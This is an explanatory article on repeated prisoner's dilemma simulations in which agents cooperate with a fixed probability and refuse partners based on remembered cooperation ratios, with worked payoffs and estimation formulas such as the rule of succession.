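# Agents that cooperate with a fixed probability, and the perceived cooperation ratio as a reputation signal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

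## The repeated game, the right to refuse, and the baseline with pure types

The perceived cooperation ratio is a simple form of reputation in models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game used to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate. It is one agent's estimate, from the games it remembers, of how often a particular partner cooperates. The estimate matters most when agents behave with some randomness. In the models that use it, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability, ρ, in every game, whatever its partner does or has done. Other agents cannot observe ρ, so they decide whether to play with a partner again based only on its past moves.

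Most of the simulation work on such agents comes from Haluk Bingöl, a computer scientist at Bogazici University in Istanbul, and successive co-authors. *Forgiveness is an Adaptation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory* (Turker and Bingol, 2021) traces this work back to a 2014 model without randomness. Every agent in that model was a pure type that either always cooperated (ρ = 1) or always defected (ρ = 0). Much of the model can be analyzed by hand, which makes it a useful baseline for the later ones.

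### The game and its payoffs

In a single prisoner's dilemma, two players move at the same time, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The simulations use the values that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard: S = 0, P = 1, R = 3 and T = 5.

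| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | you 3, partner 3 | you 0, partner 5 |
| You defect | you 5, partner 0 | you 1, partner 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if S < P < R < T. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does (with the standard values, 5 against 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 against 0 if it defects), yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. The repeated game also requires S + T < 2R. Otherwise, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With these values, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 per game, compared with 3 for always cooperating.

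The prisoner's dilemma has been played as a repeated game from the beginning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row in early 1950. Repetition matters because a player can respond to the partner's earlier moves. The best-known strategy that does this is Tit-for-Tat, which won Axelrod's computer tournament. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability ρ cannot adjust its moves in this way, so the models let it respond to defection by declining the game.

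### Matching, memory and refusal

In each round of all the models, the program picks two agents at random from a population of N and offers them a game. τ is the average number of times any two agents meet in one run, so a run has τN(N−1)/2 rounds, or roughly τN²/2, and each agent takes part in about τN of them. With N = 100 and τ = 5, that makes about 25,000 rounds and 500 meetings per agent. Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, point out that τ counts invitations rather than games, since a pair that meets may well not play.

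Each agent keeps records of the partners it has played. Its memory size M is the number of partners it can keep on record at one time, and the memory ratio μ = M/N is that number as a share of the population. Elsewhere in the literature, "memory" usually means the number of past rounds a strategy takes into account. *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2016) illustrates the difference with Tit-for-Tat, which looks back only one round but does so for every partner.

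Under the choice-and-refusal rule, an agent declines to play another agent it remembers as a defector. It accepts if it remembers the other as a cooperator or has no record of it. The game takes place only if both accept; otherwise, neither payoff changes.

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, by Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994; first circulated as a working paper in 1993), changed Axelrod's tournament so that players could seek out some opponents and refuse others. Mutual cooperation emerged faster than under round-robin matching, where everyone must play everyone. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, cites earlier models by Rudolf Schuessler and Philip Kitcher in which cooperators could invade a population of defectors once they could refuse to play anyone who had defected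 before.

The original mechanism was more complex than the one in the later simulations. In the model of Ashlock and colleagues, each player held an expected payoff for every other player and updated it as a weighted average of past results. It offered a game to the player with the highest expected payoff and refused offers from anyone below a minimum tolerance level. A player whose offer was refused received a small refusal payoff, and one who neither made nor accepted offers received a "wallflower" payoff. The strategies were small automata that evolved over generations. Most populations ended in nearly full cooperation, but when players tolerated few defections, or lost little from refusal and isolation, some populations ended up with no one playing at all.

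Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994) explain in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal* that choice helps defectors find victims, while refusal helps victims escape. They add that players who always cooperate can use the two together to survive an invasion by players who always defect, whereas in Axelrod's experiments cooperation could evolve only if players answered defection with defection. The Bogazici models keep the name "choice and refusal" but match players at random, so defectors cannot seek out cooperators. This makes the setting somewhat more favorable to cooperators than the original.

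The payoff for not playing also differs between models. Smucker and colleagues gave a "wallflower", a player who does not play, 1.6 points, more than the 1 point for mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar "optional" prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for staying out lies between P and R, so a rational player takes part only if she expects cooperation. In the Bogazici models a cancelled game is worth 0, the same as S and less than P. A cooperator therefore gets the same payoff whether it plays a defector or refuses, while a defector that refuses another defector gives up a point.

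The right to leave does not produce cooperation by itself either. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) analyses an evolutionary model in which players can commit in advance to cooperate and can also leave the game. The exit option made players much more willing to accept the commitment, but many then left the game, and cooperation did not follow.

### The 2014 model

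Çetin and Bingöl (2014), in *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, credit the refusal rule to Leigh Tesfatsion, whose *A Trade Network Game with Endogenous Partner Selection* lets buyers and sellers choose and refuse trading partners. They ask how much memory a population needs before refusal protects it. Their population of N agents consists of a set C that always cooperate and a set D that always defect, and δ = |D|/N is the share of defectors. All agents, including defectors, have the same memory size and follow the refusal rule.

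The average payoff of a cooperator is the easier one to find. Over a run it has about τN meetings. In a share 1−δ of them the other agent is also a cooperator. Neither has ever defected, so both accept and each earns R. In the remaining share δ the other agent is a defector, and the cooperator ends up with 0 whether it plays or refuses. Its average payoff is therefore

R(1−δ)τN.

Memory size does not appear in this expression, and in the simulations too the cooperators' average hardly moved as memory grew.

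For defectors the answer depends on who remembers them, and Çetin and Bingöl could solve only the two extreme cases. If nobody has any memory, nobody refuses, and every meeting leads to a game. A defector earns T from the share 1−δ of its meetings that are with cooperators and P from the rest:

[T(1−δ) + Pδ]τN = (5−4δ)τN.

This exceeds the cooperators' payoff by (2−δ)τN, so without memory defection always pays better.

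If everybody can remember everybody, a defector gets one game out of each other agent. Each cooperator plays it once, loses, and refuses from then on. Each of the other defectors also plays it once and then refuses. Over a run long enough for every pair to meet, the defector collects

T|C| + P(|D|−1).

Here τ has dropped out because a defector earns nothing more once its first games are over, while cooperators go on earning R from one another at every meeting. Setting the two averages equal shows that cooperators catch up after about two meetings per pair if half the population defects, and after nearly five if nine in ten do. These figures slightly overstate how long cooperators need, because in a short run some pairs never meet and defectors miss part of their income.

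### A population of one hundred

One of the settings that Çetin and Bingöl simulated is N = 100, δ = 0.5 and τ = 5. Cooperators then earn 3 × 0.5 × 5 × 100 = 750 on average, with or without memory. Defectors earn twice as much, (5 − 2) × 500 = 1,500, when agents have no memory, but 5 × 50 + 1 × 49 = 299 when agents have full memory.

Later studies in the series summarize such comparisons with the payoff ratio φ, which Cinar and Bingol define as the average payoff of cooperators divided by the average payoff of the whole population. A value above 1 means that cooperators do better than defectors. In the worked case, φ is 750/1,125, or 0.67, without memory and 750/524.5, or 1.43, with full memory. The maximum φ depends on the share of defectors, δ. If defectors earned nothing, φ would be 1/(1−δ), which is 2 when half the agents defect. The same φ can therefore indicate a large lead in one population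 and a modest one in another.

| N = 100, half defectors, τ = 5 | Cooperators | Defectors | Whole population | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 750 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 0.67 |
| Full memory | 750 | 299 | 524.5 | 1.43 |
| Full memory, defectors never refuse | 750 | 495 | 622.5 | 1.20 |

The last row changes a debatable assumption by letting defectors accept every game, as Görkem and Bingol (2021) do in *Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Cinar and Bingol concede that, with these payoffs, a defector loses nothing by playing another defector. A defector then earns P at all of its meetings with the other 49 defectors, about 245 points instead of 49. Cooperators still win in this example, but however long the run, they now stay ahead only while fewer than three quarters of the population defect. Beyond that point, defectors earn more from one another than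 the few cooperators do. The original model has no such limit.

The table also shows that memory cuts defectors off from cooperators, while cooperators' payoffs stay exactly the same. The population as a whole earns less than half of what it earned without memory, because each game between a cooperator and a defector adds 5 points to the total and refusal cancels most of those games. φ still rises because it measures relative success, which matters when agents compete to reproduce but is a poor guide to whether anybody is better off.

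This result depends on S being exactly 0. Cetin and Bingol observe in their 2016 paper that a cooperator then gets the same payoff whether it plays a defector or refuses, and that this is no longer true once S is negative. If S were −1 and a cancelled game still gave 0, a cooperator without memory in the worked case would lose a point in each of about 250 games with defectors and finish on 500. With full memory it would lose only 50 points and finish on 700. Memory would benefit cooperators directly, although the game would still meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who builds a model with refusal therefore has to choose the payoff for not playing as carefully as the other four.

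For memory sizes between none and full, Çetin and Bingöl used simulation. They ran every combination of memory size and number of defectors, each from 0 to 100, with τ at 2 and at 5, and averaged 20 runs per combination. For a given share of defectors, they found a critical memory size above which cooperators earned more than defectors and below which they earned less. It was below full memory, so cooperators could earn more than defectors without keeping track of everyone. The critical size depended on the share of defectors and on which of five rules agents used to choose whom to forget when they ran out of memory. It was smaller in longer runs.

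All of this assumes that an agent's record is correct, and with pure types it always is. One game is enough to reveal an agent's type, since an agent that defects once always defects (ρ = 0) and one that cooperates once always cooperates (ρ = 1). Görkem and Bingol checked this by simulation. When they set the chance that an agent acts against its type to zero and made memory large enough to hold most agents, cooperators gained nothing by playing a partner two or three times before judging it. In the worked case, each additional trial game would give every defector up to 250 more points, 5 from its game with each of the 50 cooperators. Cooperators also never refuse each other by mistake, because they never defect.

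## Replacing pure types with agents that cooperate at a fixed probability

In the 2014 model, agents always cooperate or always defect, so an agent needs only one game to classify a partner permanently. In their 2016 paper, Cetin and Bingol instead gave each agent its own probability of defecting. They wanted agents to differ in behavior as well as memory size so that they could follow both traits across generations. Turker and Bingol justify the change by saying that life is a gradient of gray, and they call agents that always cooperate or always defect "radicals".

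An agent counts as a cooperator if its cooperation probability ρ is above 0.5 and as a defector if ρ is below 0.5. Pure cooperators have ρ = 1 and pure defectors have ρ = 0.

### Three notations for the same agent

The papers define this agent in three ways, which makes it easy to read a result backwards. In Cetin and Bingol's paper, ρ is the probability of defecting, so an agent with ρ = 0.1 cooperates nine times in ten. Cinar and Bingol instead use ρ for the probability of cooperating. Görkem and Bingol keep the labels "cooperator" and "defector" but add a probability ε, below 0.5, that an agent acts against its label. With ρ as the probability of cooperating, a cooperator then has ρ = 1 − ε and a defector has ρ = ε. This form is narrower than the others because both types share the same ε, so it cannot describe reliable cooperators who face erratic defectors. A misprint in Turker and Bingol's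 paper assigns ρ = 0 to the pure cooperator, the reverse of the scale they define a few lines earlier.

The populations differ too. Cetin and Bingol drew each agent's starting value at random between 0 and 1. Cinar and Bingol set 50 agents at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1, and got similar results with 0.75 and 0.25. Görkem and Bingol's ε = 0.1 also gives values of 0.9 and 0.1. Turker and Bingol spread their agents evenly over 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They count only agents above 0.5 as cooperators, which covers 10 of the 21 values.

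### What a game is worth

Let an agent with cooperation probability p play one with probability q. Both cooperate with probability pq, which pays the first agent 3. It cooperates alone with probability p(1−q) and gets 0, defects alone with probability (1−p)q and gets 5, and defects together with its partner with probability (1−p)(1−q) and gets 1. Its expected payoff per game is therefore

3pq + 5(1−p)q + (1−p)(1−q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

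For the two values that the simulations use most, this gives the first agent:

| | Partner cooperates with probability 0.9 | Partner cooperates with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability 0.9 | 2.89 | 0.41 |
| Own probability 0.1 | 4.41 | 1.29 |

These four numbers form a milder prisoner's dilemma than 3, 0, 5 and 1. The formula also shows that the dilemma holds at every value of p and q, since raising p lowers the agent's payoff by 1+q per unit of p. The loss is larger against a more cooperative partner. An agent that lowers its probability by 0.1 gains 0.1 points per game against a pure defector and 0.2 against a pure cooperator. Since the payoff is linear in p, no value between 0 and 1 is ever best. A ρ of 0.9 makes sense as a trait that the modeler assigns, but hardly as a choice by a payoff-maximizing agent. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity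 under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses a similar argument to leave out randomized actions, because in any given situation one of the two moves gives a higher payoff unless they tie.

With random matching and no refusal, an agent's expected payoff depends on the rest of the population only through its average q. In all of these populations the average is 0.5, at least at the start, so an agent earns about 3 − 1.5p per game. A pure defector gets 3 and a pure cooperator 1.5. In the population split between 0.9 and 0.1, cooperators average 1.65 and defectors 2.85, and the payoff ratio φ is 0.73.

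A partner's ρ does not change in response to kindness or retaliation, so Görkem and Bingol treat refusing to play as the cooperators' only protection. If cooperators could recognize and refuse every defector while defectors kept playing one another, cooperators would earn 2.89 in half of their meetings, or about 1.45 per meeting. Defectors would earn 1.29 in half of theirs, or about 0.65 per meeting, and φ would rise to 1.38.

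Cooperators nevertheless earn less than the 1.65 they had before. Among pure types, a cooperator loses nothing when a game with a defector is refused. Here that game would have given the cooperator 0.41 on average, since the defector sometimes cooperates and the cooperator sometimes defects. Defectors lose much more from refusal, so cooperators gain relative to defectors even though their own payoff falls.

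### Dispositions, slips and misread moves

Suppose an agent has recorded nine cooperations and one defection by a partner. The partner may be disposed to cooperate nine times in ten, it may intend always to cooperate but have slipped once, or it may have cooperated all ten times and the agent misread one move. These possibilities need different models, even though all three can produce the same record.

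Görkem and Bingol call the disposition a "mixed strategy", which can mislead a reader trained in economics. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the usual definitions. A player with a mixed strategy draws one pure strategy at random before play starts and then sticks to it. A player who randomizes again in every round has a behavior strategy, and that is the fixed-probability agent. The difference does not show in a first game. An agent that draws "always cooperate" with probability 0.9 and "always defect" otherwise cooperates in 90 percent of first games, exactly like an agent with ρ = 0.9. It shows in the second:

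| Chance over two games | One draw before play | New draw in every game (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperations | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.18 |
| Two defections | 0.10 | 0.01 |

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that, as long as a player keeps playing a repeated game, an opponent drawn at random from a set of strategies that ignore the past gives that player the same expected payoff as one suitably randomizing opponent. For a player with a fixed p, this follows from the formula above, which is linear in q. The two cases differ once players can refuse to play, because cooperators can shut out a pure defector after a single loss but can't be as certain about an agent that randomizes every time.

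Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, assume that players slip, doing the opposite of what they intend, with a small probability ε. An intended cooperation probability p then becomes (1−ε)p + ε(1−p), which is 1 − ε for an agent that always means to cooperate and ε for one that always means to defect. Görkem and Bingol's agents can therefore be described equally well as pure types with a 10 percent slip rate or as agents with dispositions of 0.9 and 0.1, and no record of their moves could show which description is correct. Adding slips to agents that already have a ρ only changes the value of ρ, so an agent with ρ = 0.9 and a 10 percent slip rate is the same as an agent with ρ = 0.82 and no slips.

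Mistakes matter much more when a strategy reacts to its partner. Baek and colleagues point out that one mistaken defection between two Tit-for-Tat players can start a long series of retaliatory defections that lowers their payoffs, whereas two players who always cooperate do not have this problem. Fixed-probability agents do not respond to earlier moves, so a deviation can have a lasting effect only by influencing whether the partner refuses to play again.

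An observation error affects the record of a move but not the move itself. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* distinguishes it from a slip, which usually becomes common knowledge, whereas a misread move was made as intended and only the other player's interpretation is wrong. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) represents this with a signal that depends on the partner's move but is sometimes wrong. In the model in *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), a single round in which both players cooperate can leave four different pairs of private records, because each player may or may not see the other's move correctly. Without such noise, the two records always agree.

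When a model includes observation errors, its payoffs can still reveal the partner's move. Under the standard values of 0, 1, 3 and 5, each score belongs to one outcome, so a player can work out its partner's move from its own score. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, a player's payoff in a round depends on its own move and the signal it receives, so the player can't learn more about its partner's move from the score than from the signal.

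Reputation models can also include assessment errors. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, with probability μ, a player's new reputation is the opposite of what the social norm prescribes, even when everyone has seen the move correctly. The Bogazici simulations contain no errors of observation or assessment. Agents record each move correctly and misjudge a partner only when a short run of observations is unrepresentative. Misread moves would make these judgements worse because they would also bias the long-run average.

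Experiments with people show that it is hard to identify the source of randomness from moves alone. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of data from the same experimental treatment. One attributed the pure strategy Tit-for-Tat to 55 percent of the subjects, while the other attributed a single randomizing strategy, "semi-grim", to 90 percent. Romero and Rosokha then had subjects write down their strategies, including the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. When they applied the second kind of analysis to the resulting moves, semi-grim came out among the most popular strategies, although no subject had constructed it.

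Backhaus and Breitmoser show the opposite danger of finding types that do not exist. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and grouped the people by their share of heads. Every run produced at least three clusters, one near 50 percent and others near 15 and 85 percent, although the coins were identical. Identical fixed-probability agents would look just as varied if we saw only four games from each.

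### A strategy with no reciprocity

An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p is a special case of the memory-one strategies that game theorists usually study. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Baek and colleagues list them in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first, so the fixed-probability agent is (p, p, p, p).

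| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-grim | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reactive strategies are the smaller family in which an agent's move depends only on its partner's last move. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) describes each one by its probabilities of cooperating on the opening move, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. The last two probabilities each appear twice in the four-number form, as they do for Tit-for-Tat. On a square plot with these two probabilities as axes, the fixed-probability agents lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

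Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, define a player's degree of reciprocity, r, as its chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates minus its chance after the partner defects. Tit-for-Tat has r = 1, and every fixed-probability agent, which lies on that diagonal, has r = 0. In their game a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Each additional unit of cooperation costs a player c and brings back b·r from the partner, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if the partner's r exceeds c/b. Cooperating more therefore never raises a player's payoff against an agent with r = 0, which is the general reason a lower p always earned more in the payoff formula.

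Restricting players to a single probability of cooperating also affects what they can learn. Wolfe and Plotkin cite theoretical work in which players adjust only that probability to raise their payoff and end up at "always defect" or at its payoffs. In their own simulations, players could adjust their replies to cooperation and to defection separately. When these players also learned at different speeds, they reached generous Tit-for-Tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives some defections.

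Refusal restores a little of the ability to punish that a fixed probability removes, since an agent can deny a partner a game. But the partner's ρ stays the same however often others refuse to play with it, so refusal in these models sorts partners without giving them an incentive to cooperate more.

Fixed-probability agents are a poor model of how people play two-player repeated games. Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalyzed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. Their cooperating subjects roughly followed the semi-grim pattern in the table, cooperating with a probability of about 0.9 after mutual cooperation and about 0.1 after mutual defection. Only their defecting type, which defects with high probability in every round, comes close to a fixed ρ. Romero and Rosokha found that most of the strategies their subjects wrote down involved randomizing, but that subjects moved over time toward Tit-for-Tat,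 "always defect" and Grim Trigger, which stops cooperating for good after a defection. Both pairs of researchers find that cooperative subjects respond to what just happened, but they disagree about how much people truly randomize. Backhaus and Breitmoser suspect that asking for written strategies favors simple ones.

A fixed probability of cooperation, ρ, gives every partner a constant true value, so a modeler can compare an agent's opinion of a partner with that value and count the misjudgements. A reciprocating partner has no such value, because its rate of cooperation depends on who is playing it.

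### What one game no longer reveals

After this change, a single game no longer proves a partner's type. Görkem and Bingol note that with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, about 10 percent of cooperators defect in their first game with a partner and about 10 percent of defectors cooperate. Types are harder to identify in the evenly spread population of Turker and Bingol, because many agents have probabilities near the middle of the range. Their 21 values imply that about 21 percent of the agents that defect in a first game are cooperators, and about 26 percent of those that cooperate are not.

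When agents cooperate with a fixed probability, different agents can also perceive the same agent differently at the same time, as Cetin and Bingol observe. If an agent with ρ = 0.9 plays 50 partners once each, about five will see it defect and the rest will see it cooperate. Any two of these partners hold opposite views of it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, whereas with pure types they never disagree. A perceived cooperation ratio therefore depends on both the agent judging and the agent being judged. In the public-reputation model of Glynatsi and colleagues, by contrast, the whole population shares one opinion of each player, even when that opinion is mistaken.

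Two highly cooperative agents can stop playing each other for the same reason. When two agents with ρ = 0.9 first meet, at least one of them defects in 19 percent of cases. If agents refuse to play again after a single defection, each then loses a partner with whom it would average 2.89 points a game.

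## Estimating a partner's cooperation ratio from past games

Since one game no longer settles a partner's type, agents have to estimate its cooperation probability, ρ, from several. The simplest estimate is the share of remembered games in which the partner cooperated. After c cooperations and d defections, this raw ratio is

t = c/(c+d).

Cinar and Bingol took the raw ratio over from the earlier models and then replaced it. They objected that a partner that cooperated in its only game gets the same score of 1 as one that cooperated in all ten, although people put more trust in someone who has been honest with them many times. Their replacement is a form of Laplace's rule of succession, which Görkem and Bingol also use:

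t = (c+1)/(c+d+2).

### Deriving the rule of succession

The rule works as if the agent had already seen the partner cooperate once and defect once. It follows from Bayes' theorem if the agent starts by treating every value of ρ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Successive moves of a fixed-probability agent are independent, so for a given ρ the probability of a particular sequence of c cooperations and d defections is ρ^c (1−ρ)^d. When all values of ρ start out equally likely, the updated probability density of ρ is proportional to that same expression. Statisticians call this a Beta distribution with parameters c+1 and d+1. Its mean is

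∫ρ^(c+1) (1−ρ)^d dρ ÷ ∫ρ^c (1−ρ)^d dρ,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫ρ^a (1−ρ)^b dρ = a! b!/(a+b+1)! for whole numbers a and b, the mean equals

[(c+1)! d!/(c+d+2)!] ÷ [c! d!/(c+d+1)!] = (c+1)/(c+d+2).

This mean is also the probability that the partner cooperates in the next game. The raw ratio is the peak of the same distribution, the value of ρ that makes the record most likely. After one cooperation in one game, the density is 2ρ, which peaks at 1 but has a mean of 2/3. After ten cooperations in ten games, it is 11ρ^10, which still peaks at 1 but has a mean of 11/12, or 0.92.

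Electronic commerce researchers used the same formula to rate traders who do not know each other. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) replaces c and d with amounts of positive and negative feedback. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) defines trust as the mean of the Beta distribution and assumes that all values are equally likely only when two agents are complete strangers. Its general version starts from a Beta distribution with any parameters a and b, which gives the estimate (a+c)/(a+b+c+d).

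The general version lets a modeler include what agents know about the population. If ρ averages 0.2, setting a = 1 and b = 4 gives a stranger an estimate of 0.2, which rises to 0.33 after one cooperation. The rule of succession would give 0.67 after the same cooperation.

A uniform starting assumption exactly matches the random first generation in Cetin and Bingol's 2016 model, but not Cinar and Bingol's population, where half the agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. There, an agent that cooperates in its first game has a 0.9 probability of being a cooperator, so the probability that it cooperates in the next game is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. This is lower than the raw ratio of 1 and higher than the 0.67 estimated from a uniform starting assumption.

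### When the choice of formula matters

| Record | Raw ratio | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| No games | undefined | 0.50 |
| 0 cooperations in 1 game | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 10 in 10 | 1 | 0.92 |

After n games, the rule of succession estimates a partner's cooperation ratio as a weighted average of the raw ratio, with weight n/(n+2), and 0.5, with weight 2/(n+2). This moves the estimate toward 0.5, and the effect weakens as games accumulate.

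The rule never moves an estimate across 0.5, because both it and the raw ratio exceed 0.5 exactly when c is greater than d. An agent that accepts only partners above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions with either formula, except when a partner has no record. The raw ratio is then undefined, and the rule gives exactly 0.5, which would mean refusal. If agents refused all strangers, nobody would ever play, so the models have agents accept strangers under a separate rule.

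At other thresholds the formulas can lead to different decisions. Görkem and Bingol describe what happens at 0.7 under the rule of succession. A single cooperation gives a ratio of only 0.67, so an agent that judges partners after one game refuses all of them. With the raw ratio, it would accept those that cooperated. At a threshold of 0.3, a partner that defects in its first game gets another under the rule of succession, which gives 0.33, but not under the raw ratio, which gives 0.

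The formulas can also lead to different decisions when an agent averages several estimates. Suppose one acquaintance has seen a partner cooperate in its only game and another has seen it cooperate once in five. The raw ratios of 1 and 0.2 average 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The rule gives 0.67 and 0.29, which average 0.48, below the threshold. Cinar and Bingol point out that the change of formula affects only agents that average estimates. Agents that go by the best or the worst estimate they receive make the same decisions under either formula, since the change never moves an individual estimate across 0.5.

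### How often a short record misleads

An agent with ρ = 0.9 misleads a partner after three games if it defects in two or all of them. The probability is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³, or 0.028. The same calculation for other values gives the chance that the majority of n games points to the wrong type:

| Partner's ρ | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
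| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The figures are the same for defectors, with 0.1 in place of 0.9 and so on. Two additional games remove most of the errors about a partner at 0.9, but more than a quarter of partners at 0.6 are still misclassified after nine games. These figures assume that all n games are played, but an agent that refuses to play a partner again after an early defection never collects the rest of the evidence.

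Ties are possible when the number of games is even. Under the rule "accept if t is above 0.5", a tie counts as evidence of a defector, so the errors fall mostly on cooperators. After two games, an agent with ρ = 0.9 looks like a defector with probability 0.19, because a single defection lowers t to 0.5. An agent with ρ = 0.1 looks like a cooperator with probability only 0.01, because it has to cooperate in both games.

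### How many games an accurate estimate takes

Deciding which side of 0.5 a partner is on is easier than measuring its ρ. Mui and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from its true value, to find how many games a measurement needs. For n independent games, the probability that the raw ratio misses ρ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability below δ, an agent needs

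n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, gives 184.4, which rounds up to 185 games. Halving the error to 0.05 takes about four times as many, 738.

The simulations of Cinar and Bingol and of Görkem and Bingol average only 30 meetings per pair, and not all of these become games. With 30 games, the same bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true value.

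The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every ρ. Moves vary most at ρ = 0.5, where the usual normal approximation gives about 96 games for an error of 0.1. At ρ = 0.9 it gives about 35, so an agent that actually played 30 games with a reliable cooperator would come close to an error of 0.1.

Mui and colleagues concede that independence is an unrealistic assumption for agents who meet repeatedly, because real partners react to each other. Fixed-probability agents satisfy it by definition, so they are one of the few cases where the bound applies without qualification.

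The number of games needed to classify a partner depends on how far its ρ is from 0.5. Three games are enough to classify a partner at 0.9 correctly 97 percent of the time. It takes roughly 270 games to establish with 95 percent confidence that a partner at 0.55, one of the 21 values in Turker and Bingol's population, is above 0.5. Misclassifying a partner this close to 0.5 has little effect on payoffs, though. An agent with ρ = 0.9 earns an average of 1.81 points per game against a partner at 0.55 and 1.50 against one at 0.45, a difference of 0.31. The difference between partners at 0.9 and 0.1 is 2.48.

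### What the ratio leaves out

In a population with only two types, ρ and 1−ρ, the agent has an easier question to answer: which of the two values does this partner have? A record of c cooperations and d defections has probability ρ^c (1−ρ)^d if the partner is a cooperator and (1−ρ)^c ρ^d if it is a defector. Dividing one by the other gives

(ρ/(1−ρ))^(c−d).

If the two types are equally common, this number is the odds that the partner is a cooperator. With types at 0.9 and 0.1, each cooperation multiplies the odds by 9 and each defection divides them by 9, so a cooperation and a defection cancel out and the odds depend only on the difference c−d.

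The ratio depends on c and d in a different way, and it can rank partners in the wrong order:

| Record | c−d | Raw ratio | Rule of succession | Chance of a cooperator, types 0.9 and 0.1 | Chance that ρ is above 0.5, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 6 in 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 51 in 100 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

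If every partner cooperates with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, six cooperations in ten games favor the cooperative type by 81 to 1, while one cooperation in one game favors it by only 9 to 1. Yet both the raw ratio and the rule of succession give the partner with one game the higher score. The rule of succession accounts for the number of games, but it is designed to estimate ρ when any value is possible. The last column shows how to interpret the same records in a population where that is true. There, 51 cooperations in 100 games are weak evidence of whether a partner's ρ is above or below 0.5.

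Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, call the sample proportion the strength of the evidence and the sample size its weight, and note that computational models of judgment usually combine the two into one number. An agent that keeps only the raw ratio also reduces the evidence to one number, and without the sample size it cannot update the ratio correctly. For example, another cooperation raises 0.6 to 0.67 if the record has five games, but to 0.64 if it has ten. The Bogazici agents store c and d separately, so they lose the sample size only when they compute the ratio. The loss matters most when agents share their estimates, because an agent that receives only a ratio cannot tell how many games it is based on.

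When the two types are symmetric and equally common, the majority rule still picks the more likely type, since the odds exceed 1 exactly when c exceeds d. It can fail when one type is more common. If nine agents in ten are defectors, the odds that a stranger is a cooperator start at 1 to 9, and a single cooperation only brings them to even. The stranger needs a lead of two cooperations before it is more likely to be a cooperator.

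The difference c−d is a sufficient summary only if the two types' cooperation probabilities sum to 1. Suppose cooperators have ρ = 0.9 and defectors have ρ = 0.4. Each cooperation then multiplies the odds that the partner is a cooperator by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while each defection divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. It takes more than two cooperations to make up for one defection, so an agent that judges its partner by the majority of past moves is too lenient.

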